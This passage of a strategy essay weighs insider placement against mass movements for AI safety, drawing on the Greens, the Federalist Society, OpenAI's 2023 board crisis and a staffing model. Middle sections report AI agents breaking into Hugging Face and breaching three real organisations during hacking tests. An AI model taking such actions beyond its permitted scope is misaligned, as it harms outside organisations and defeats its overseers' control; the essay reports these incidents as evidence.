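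Buden takes a darker view of the generation of 1968 in office. He grants that it helped to establish women's and minority rights and environmental awareness, but says that it never led any of the great economic changes of its time and went along with them, offering only modest criticism. He also says that Western governments used its values to justify war. Kosovo fits this complaint quite well, though Buden does not show that Western governments would have fought fewer wars if the Greens had stayed out of office.

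The outcome also fits Selznick's distinction. Schröder's majority depended on the Greens' 47 seats, and the Greens risked losing their own voters if they gave up on closing nuclear plants. They had less bargaining power over Kosovo, where Schröder could rely on votes from the opposition. Unlike the Action Party's leaders in the Risorgimento, the Greens had entered government as a party and had to face their voters again.

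### The Federalist Society

American conservatives had a similar complaint about judges. Republican presidents appointed Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens and David Souter to the Supreme Court, and all three came to vote mostly with its liberals. Justices hold office for life, cannot have their pay cut and have almost no higher job to seek, so income and promotion explain little of this change. Conservatives thought justices moved left to earn praise from newspapers and law professors, and called this the "Greenhouse effect", after Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the New York Times.

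The Federalist Society gave such people another group to please. As Steven Teles describes in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, it asked little of its members. Because it took no official positions, libertarians and religious conservatives could both belong, and an ambitious student could attend a debate without committing himself to anything. The debates usually included a liberal, which gave members practice against strong opponents and made the Society respectable. The Society also introduced members to judges and officials, which helped careers that conservative views might otherwise have hurt.

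Amanda Hollis-Brusky, another political scientist, examined how this affected the courts in *Ideas with Consequences* (2015). She identified lawyers, judges and scholars connected with the Society in several important constitutional cases, and compared speeches at its conferences with later Supreme Court opinions. She found the same arguments in decisions on gun ownership, campaign spending and the powers of Congress. In her account, the Society provides judges with developed arguments for conservative decisions. It also gives them an audience that knows them, applauds consistency and notices lapses. When President George W. Bush nominated his lawyer Harriet Miers to the Court in 2005, conservatives objected that they had no evidence of her legal philosophy. She withdrew, and Bush chose Samuel Alito, a long-standing member of the Society.

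The Miers episode shows why it is hard to attribute justices' firmness to their audience alone. If presidents appoint only people who have held firm for twenty years, the new justices will hold firm whether or not an audience approves. The law professor Michael Dorf pointed out in 2007 that, of the twelve justices Republicans had appointed since 1969, the six with experience in the federal executive branch stayed conservative and the six without it were more moderate. Work in a Republican administration may have hardened their views, but it also let presidents see what those views were. Teles and Hollis-Brusky show that the Society made it easier both to strengthen lawyers' views and to judge them before appointment, but cannot say which mattered more.

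The network does not control its members either. In 2012 Chief Justice John Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold most of President Obama's health insurance law, and many conservatives called him a traitor. Even so, he accepted the Society's lawyers' argument that Congress could not use its power over commerce to make people buy insurance, and upheld the requirement as a tax instead.

The Federalist Society succeeded by using the same mechanisms that weaken other entrants' commitments. It selects people early, helps them get promoted, and surrounds them with colleagues whose respect they want to keep. A conservative judge who disappointed the Society risked losing a circle of friends outside his court. AI safety's fellowships and forums do some of this, but its social life overlaps much more with the institutions it wants to change. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a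 safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or lovers either in the same office or at one of the leading companies. A researcher who criticises her employer, as the movement sent her to do, may therefore lose friends.

### Two weeks of economics

Few studies have measured whether a new intellectual setting changes what established professionals do. The best is *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu. It examines the short economics courses that the law professor Henry Manne ran for federal judges between 1976 and 1999, with money from companies and conservative foundations. The main course lasted about two weeks, and its teachers included Milton Friedman and, from the left, Paul Samuelson. Almost half of all federal judges attended, including the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

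Ash and his colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using judges who had not attended as a comparison group. Courts assign most cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course did not receive easier or more suitable cases than the others. The data covered the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from lower federal courts.

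After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulatory agencies more often and enforced competition law more loosely. They also sent more offenders to prison, and for longer, which fits the economic idea that a higher expected punishment deters crime. The difference in sentences grew after 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the national sentencing guidelines.

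Judges volunteered for the course, so some may have signed up because they were already becoming keen on markets. The study compared each judge with his or her own earlier record, which removes fixed differences between those who went and those who did not, and it found no sign of a shift before the course. A judge could still have changed his or her mind in the same month as applying, but there cannot have been many such judges.

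The result is surprising because the judges had experience, public records and complete job security. Nobody paid them to rule differently, yet a two-week course changed how they ruled. An engineer at an AI company spends far longer among colleagues with a shared way of thinking. The comparison is limited, though, because most of the judges probably knew little economics and learned a method they could apply to their next case. Someone who joins a company after years of reading about the dangers of AI has already heard most of the counter-arguments.

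### Departures and a broken pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything like the promised share. Marcuse had advised radicals to do the job well, but Leike complained that he lacked the means to do it.

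Others gave related reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it came close to human-level AI. William Saunders, a safety researcher, compared the company to the builders of the Titanic. Miles Brundage, who advised it on its readiness for such systems, left in October on friendlier terms. He wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly thirty people working on the long-term dangers had left by that August.

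These departures are good evidence that the safety staff had less influence than they wanted. They also suggest that the company had not converted them, since people who have come to share their employer's outlook do not usually resign in protest. The effect on the company may have been much the same as if it had converted them, because those who objected most had left. Several, including Leike, went to Anthropic.

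Money made it harder to object in public. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it in May 2024.

For people who stayed, the pressure was less dramatic. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had still been room for research without a commercial use while he was there, but that staying insulated had probably become harder since. Another former researcher said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. A researcher in that position can keep all her convictions and still publish mostly the work that suits her employer.

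Anthropic is a harder test, because people worried about safety founded it and still run it. In its first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, the company committed to pausing development if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

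A respectable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will have the most advanced models. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The difference was that Anthropic had since become one of the leading companies, with thousands of employees, large investors and a great deal to lose by falling behind. Michels would have recognised an organisation whose leaders had come to identify its survival with its cause. Its leaders could reply that the two are connected in their case, because a company that drops out of the race can no longer influence it. The TVA's directors could have made the same argument to the conservationists, and they would have been partly right.

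Selznick later argued that leaders can protect an organisation's values by building them into its rules and structure. The pledge was a rule of that kind, but the company had written it and could remove it, which it did shortly before the pledge might have become expensive.

### The employees' letter and the pauses of 2026

The best evidence for insiders' influence came a few months later, in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees, several of them anonymous, had signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The companies may have changed their staff in other ways in the meantime, but they had not made such views disreputable.

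That summer both companies also slowed down. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of a new one.

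The employees' request may not have been the reason for the restraint. Also in July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests. A company in that position has strong reasons to stop and look for the fault even if none of its staff has worried about human extinction, because it may face lawsuits and its customers want to know whether its products will attack them.

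The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, had also begun investigating the leading companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Meta, which has much weaker ties to the AI safety field, offers a rough comparison. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If Meta would delay a model for such reasons, a company does not need many safety-minded employees to do so.

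Insiders may still have affected how the companies responded. An incident does not determine whether a company pauses for two days or two weeks, or whether it publishes an honest report. People who had spent years preparing for such a failure could explain it quickly and propose a response. The incidents may also have made it easier to sign the letter. If so, the two causes worked together, and it makes little sense to ask what share of the pause each produced.

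The companies' endorsement of the letter is ambiguous as well. The signatories had skills their employers badly needed, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff had shown that threatening to leave together could work, though they used the threat to bring back their chief executive. By Selznick's reasoning, people with that much bargaining power should be able to obtain real concessions. But an employer that endorses its employees' letter also removes the risk of signing it, and can point to the letter as proof of its good intentions. The signatories would then be closer to the TVA's local associations. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Their language matched the letter's, but neither man committed his company to stop if the other company continued.

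Selznick could describe how the TVA changed because he spent about a year there, interviewing staff and reading its files. Nobody from outside has had comparable access to an AI company and published the results. A researcher with that access would want to know who first proposed each pause, whether the proposal predated the incident, and what the managers who opposed it said. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators might be able to answer these questions if their agreements let them publish what they find, and if they do not themselves become too attached to the people they work with.

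## Whether insiders can succeed without a mass following, and in time

The 1,100 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were a kind of following, but a far narrower one than Gramsci or Dutschke wanted. Gramsci's party needed the active consent of workers and peasants. Dutschke did not expect success until most of the population had stopped accepting the existing order.

The AI safety field has relied mostly on experts, partly because so few organisations build the most advanced models and partly because it feared publicity. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, people in the field worried that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. They had some reason to worry, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped inspire the founding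 of OpenAI.

### Authority without consent at OpenAI

In November 2023 people with ties to the field held the highest formal authority at OpenAI. The board of a non-profit controlled the commercial company and could dismiss its chief executive. The independent directors, who were a majority, owned no shares in the company. One of them, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Another, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, also had links to effective altruism.

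On Friday 17 November, Toner, McCauley, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman. OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner explained that the directors had told only their lawyers because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out, Gizmodo reports.

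Brockman resigned. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and Altman, along with any employees who wanted to follow them. By Monday night 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Investors were considering legal action.

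On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman later told staff, in a message OpenAI published, that the company had not lost "a single employee".

The 97 per cent of staff who signed the letter may not all have admired Altman. Toner said employees had been led to believe that the company would collapse without him, and that they feared retaliation once his return looked likely, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley testified that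 the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner and McCauley had lost the fight, so they had reasons to deny that the revolt was a vote of confidence in Altman. But whatever the employees' motives were, the directors needed them to stay.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had not expected to destabilise the company. They had moved quickly, without warning the people the company depended on. In Gramsci's terms, they tried to dominate an organisation they did not lead, since they could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the engineers work for his replacement.

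The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than its fame suggests. WilmerHale found that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. Toner also denied that a technical advance had frightened them. So nobody knows whether the employees would have defended a decision to stop a dangerous model if the directors had shown them the evidence. The directors needed the support of a few hundred employees, the main investors and Microsoft, but not the public. A field that is good at placing people could conceivably win over a group of that size.

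The immediate result was that the field lost influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience". Toner and McCauley concluded that company self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If they are right, insiders need help from the state, which in a democracy eventually requires votes.

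### The argument over a mass movement

By late 2025 the field's supporters could cite several achievements of the "inside game" besides President Biden's executive order and Britain's testing institute. Transformer credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with getting requirements for transparency and adversarial testing into the European Union's AI Act, and safety researchers inside the companies with securing computing power for their work.

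Some of these gains, including the executive order and the computing power OpenAI promised its superalignment team, came to little. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay does less damage to the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are the field's own achievement.

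The failure of California's SB 1047 persuaded some advocates that moderation gained them little. The bill applied only to very expensive models and mainly required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections. They argue that if companies will resist even a mild bill, the field might as well build enough public pressure to pass a strong one. This argument is too pessimistic about mild bills, because California passed a narrower transparency law the following year, but it is more convincing about measures that would cost the companies a lot of money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to support candidates who favour the industry, and claims to have raised $140 million.

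Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with other constituencies, such as people already worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who campaigns on the risk of extinction, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination. Transformer adds that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over a large company than people who write research papers.

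McCoy's alliance would resemble Gramsci's historical bloc, but Gramsci expected the leading class to keep its lead through its decisive role in the economy, and the AI safety movement has no such role. In an alliance with unions and parents' groups, the movement would bring expertise and donors' money but few of the members, so it might well end up as the junior partner.

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and treat a change of demand as betrayal. But AI safety has to keep changing its demands as the technology changes. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Leicht also expects anger about jobs, inequality and the environment to take over any movement the field starts. Politicians could then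 satisfy the movement with popular rules that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Leicht also thinks the field already has public support and could lose it. In July 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He attributes the result to opposition that politicians believed was genuine. He argues that if they learned a few donors had paid to organise it, they would discount it, along with support that would have existed anyway.

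The senators' vote shows that public opinion can stop a measure without a dedicated movement. Passing a law and keeping it in force is harder, since somebody has to keep up the pressure after news coverage fades. Polls are a poor guide to whether the public would keep it up. In a survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. But British voters had also told pollsters they wanted higher public spending before they rejected Labour's tax rise in 1992. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the many prominent warnings since ChatGPT's launch have increased public interest in regulation, and argues that direct appeals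 about extinction may be the wrong way to increase it.

AI protests are growing but still small. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that a London march in February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, making it the largest AI protest Britain had seen. On 11 July about 400 people marched in San Francisco, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), or just over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched in London again after that month's attack on Hugging Face. Dutschke's SDS could draw far larger crowds, though it never came near a majority.

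The organisers of the San Francisco march have one demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major company credibly does the same. This partly answers Leicht's objection about changing demands, because it sets no computing-power threshold that would go out of date. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a frontier model and what makes a rival's promise credible.

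A movement's most extreme supporters could also harm the field. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives.

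Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, provided the public can tell them apart. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked them, but the research group Social Change Lab credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht doubts that AI safety could benefit in the same way, because its protesters and policy experts would often have the same funders.

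He would prefer small organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as artists worried about copyright, and cites Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI has lobbied openly about extinction. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, often after a cold email, and that 112 of them had backed its campaign for binding rules. Others had advised him to talk about current issues instead. Signing commits a lawmaker to very little, and Britain still had no such rules when the London marchers gathered in February. But Alfour's result is good evidence that the field can be frank about its main fear and still get a hearing from politicians.

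Leicht is right that a movement donors assemble from other people's grievances would be easy to discredit and hard to steer. His advice that the field leave mass politics alone is less convincing, because others are already organising the public. How much of a following the field needs also depends on its aim. Experts have won testing and transparency with little public help. But a halt in development would cost some of the world's richest companies enormous sums, and a government seems unlikely to impose one, and keep it in force through an election, unless voters would punish it for giving way.

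### How fast an institution's staff can change

A simple model gives a rough idea of how long permeation takes. Suppose an institution has N employees, and a share s of them belongs to a group that wants to change it. Each year a fraction d of the staff leaves and the institution grows by a fraction g, so it hires (d + g)N people. If a share h of the recruits belongs to the group, the group gains h(d + g)N members a year through hiring and loses dsN through departures. It also needs gsN additional members just to keep its share of a growing staff. Subtracting both from the gains and dividing by N gives the rate at which the group's share changes:

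ds/dt = (d + g)(h − s)

The share therefore moves towards h, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it starts at s₀, its value after t years is:

s(t) = h − (h − s₀)e^(−(d + g)t)

The inputs in the following two examples are invented.

In the first case, a university faculty does not grow, and careers last 30 years on average, so d is 1/30 and g is zero. The group starts with 10 per cent of the posts and is assumed to get half of all new appointments. It reaches 30 per cent after about 21 years and 40 per cent after about 42. It never quite reaches half, because its share of posts can only approach its share of new appointments.

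In the second, people who care about safety make up half the staff of a new company but only 10 per cent of later hires. A tenth of the staff leaves each year and the company doubles in size annually, which makes g about 0.69. After two years the group's share has fallen to about 18 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or pushed the founders out. If the company started with 100 people, the group has grown from 50 to about 73, while the total staff has grown to 400.

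Growth speeds up change in either direction. If the group had made up 10 per cent of the company at the start and half of its recruits after that, the group's share would have reached 40 per cent in under two years. This fits van Hüllen's account of the expanding West German universities. The radicals of 1968 would have made much slower progress in universities that hired only to replace retiring professors.

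The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that new and old employees are equally likely to leave, which is wrong for a faculty, where most departures are retirements. If every professor stays exactly 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, the group reaches 40 per cent after 22.5 years instead of 42. The model also assumes that members of the group leave at the same rate as everyone else, which the departures from OpenAI in 2024 make doubtful. If members of the group leave faster than others by an extra rate x, the equation becomes:

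ds/dt = (d + g)(h − s) − x(1 − h)s

If an institution of constant size fills half its vacancies from the group, and members of the group leave at 20 per cent a year while other employees leave at 10 per cent, the group's share of the staff will settle at one third.

The model also doesn't account for people who change their views after they join, or for members who join hiring committees and choose more people like themselves. Most importantly, it considers only the group's size, and a group's influence can be far smaller or larger than its share of the payroll. At OpenAI, four directors were able to dismiss the chief executive, and 747 employees were able to bring him back.

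### How much time forecasters expect

Dutschke had no deadline, so he could tell Dahrendorf that his march might take decades. Many people in AI safety think they have one. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Both companies profit when people believe such claims, but their staff also know about unpublished results.

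In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, used a demanding definition of AGI that requires a system to be better than a very good professional at every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, in 2047.

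The table applies these dates to the invented faculty, starting at 10 per cent in October 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Time left | Group's share of the faculty by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor (about 60 per cent likely by the end of 2028) | About 2 years | 13 per cent |
| Metaculus | First general AI system (October 2032) | 6 years | 17 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI on a demanding definition (2050) | About 24 years | 32 per cent |

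The forecasts describe different events, so their dates are not strictly comparable. But the difference between two years and twenty-four is much too large for definitions alone to explain.

If Clark is right, there is no time left for permeation in the ordinary sense. A student who starts a doctorate this autumn would finish too late, and a two-year fellowship in Congress would end at about the critical moment. Only people who already hold an influential post, or can reach one within a year, could make much difference. They would have to use the influence they have soon, without waiting for promotion.

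If Metaculus's date is right, there is time for short routes, such as a MATS fellowship, a post at Britain's testing institute or a job at a fast-growing company. Each might be repeated several times before 2032. Universities and permanent civil services would hardly have changed by then. A slow march through them could matter only if something like the institute's forecast proved right and the group won half of all appointments for more than twenty years, which the radicals of 1968 managed in few places.

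The slow forecast may also be wrong. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But AI forecasts have often overestimated progress too, and a careful funder would not stake everything on either date. Professorships are a reasonable bet in case there are decades left, as long as nobody counts on them to help in a crisis in 2028.

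A mass movement may not be any faster. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from how quickly the campaign against the slave trade changed the public's mind. But Transformer points out that the law against the trade came twenty years after the abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, and that slavery itself ended about three decades after that. Politics can move much faster after a shock, as it did in Germany after Fukushima, but the German movement against nuclear power was already decades old by then. AI safety advocates may get a similar opportunity, but they would have to persuade people in advance to blame the technology and demand particular rules.

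### Signs that would show whether the strategy is working

Dahrendorf objected that a march with no deadline can never fail. Short timelines partly spare AI safety this objection, but they create a worse problem. If a catastrophe happens, the field will learn that it failed when it is too late to try anything else. If none happens, supporters can take the credit and critics can say there was never any danger. Leicht makes a similar point about daily work. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction.

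The field could still announce in advance some results that would count against its strategy, and the most useful would concern expensive decisions. If insiders have real influence, at least one leading company should, by the end of 2027, say, have delayed a profitable model because its own safety staff objected, before any accident or investigation gave it another reason. The pauses of summer 2026 would not count, because the companies' agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. Outside evaluators would need to confirm the order of events. If safety staff objected to several releases and were overruled every time, the case for joining such companies to influence them would be very weak.

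Another sign of insiders' success is a safeguard that outlasts the people who granted it. The Labour government that replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024 kept Britain's testing institute, but Biden's executive order did not outlast his presidency. Anthropic's promise to pause did not last even though the company's leadership stayed the same, which is worse. A funder could list every important safeguard that insiders have won and check each year how many still apply.

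Placement programmes could report how many of their graduates can delay a release, sign off a safety test or draft a government's rules, and how many of those leave within three years. These figures would be a closer measure of influence than the number of graduates with jobs in the field. If the number of graduates kept rising while the number with such powers stayed flat, the programmes would be supplying the companies with labour and gaining little control in return.

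A test of public support should ask supporters to give something up. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept slower or more expensive AI products in return for outside safety checks. A better test is whether unions, churches or professional bodies take up one of the field's demands and campaign for it with their own money, which Leicht could hardly call astroturfing. If none has done so by 2028, advocates of a broad movement would have to admit that widespread unease about AI has not turned into support for their cause.

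None of this helps unless the field also says what it would do after a bad result, such as how much money it would move between placement and public campaigning. It has already adjusted once, when 80,000 Hours became more cautious about jobs at AI companies after OpenAI's board crisis.
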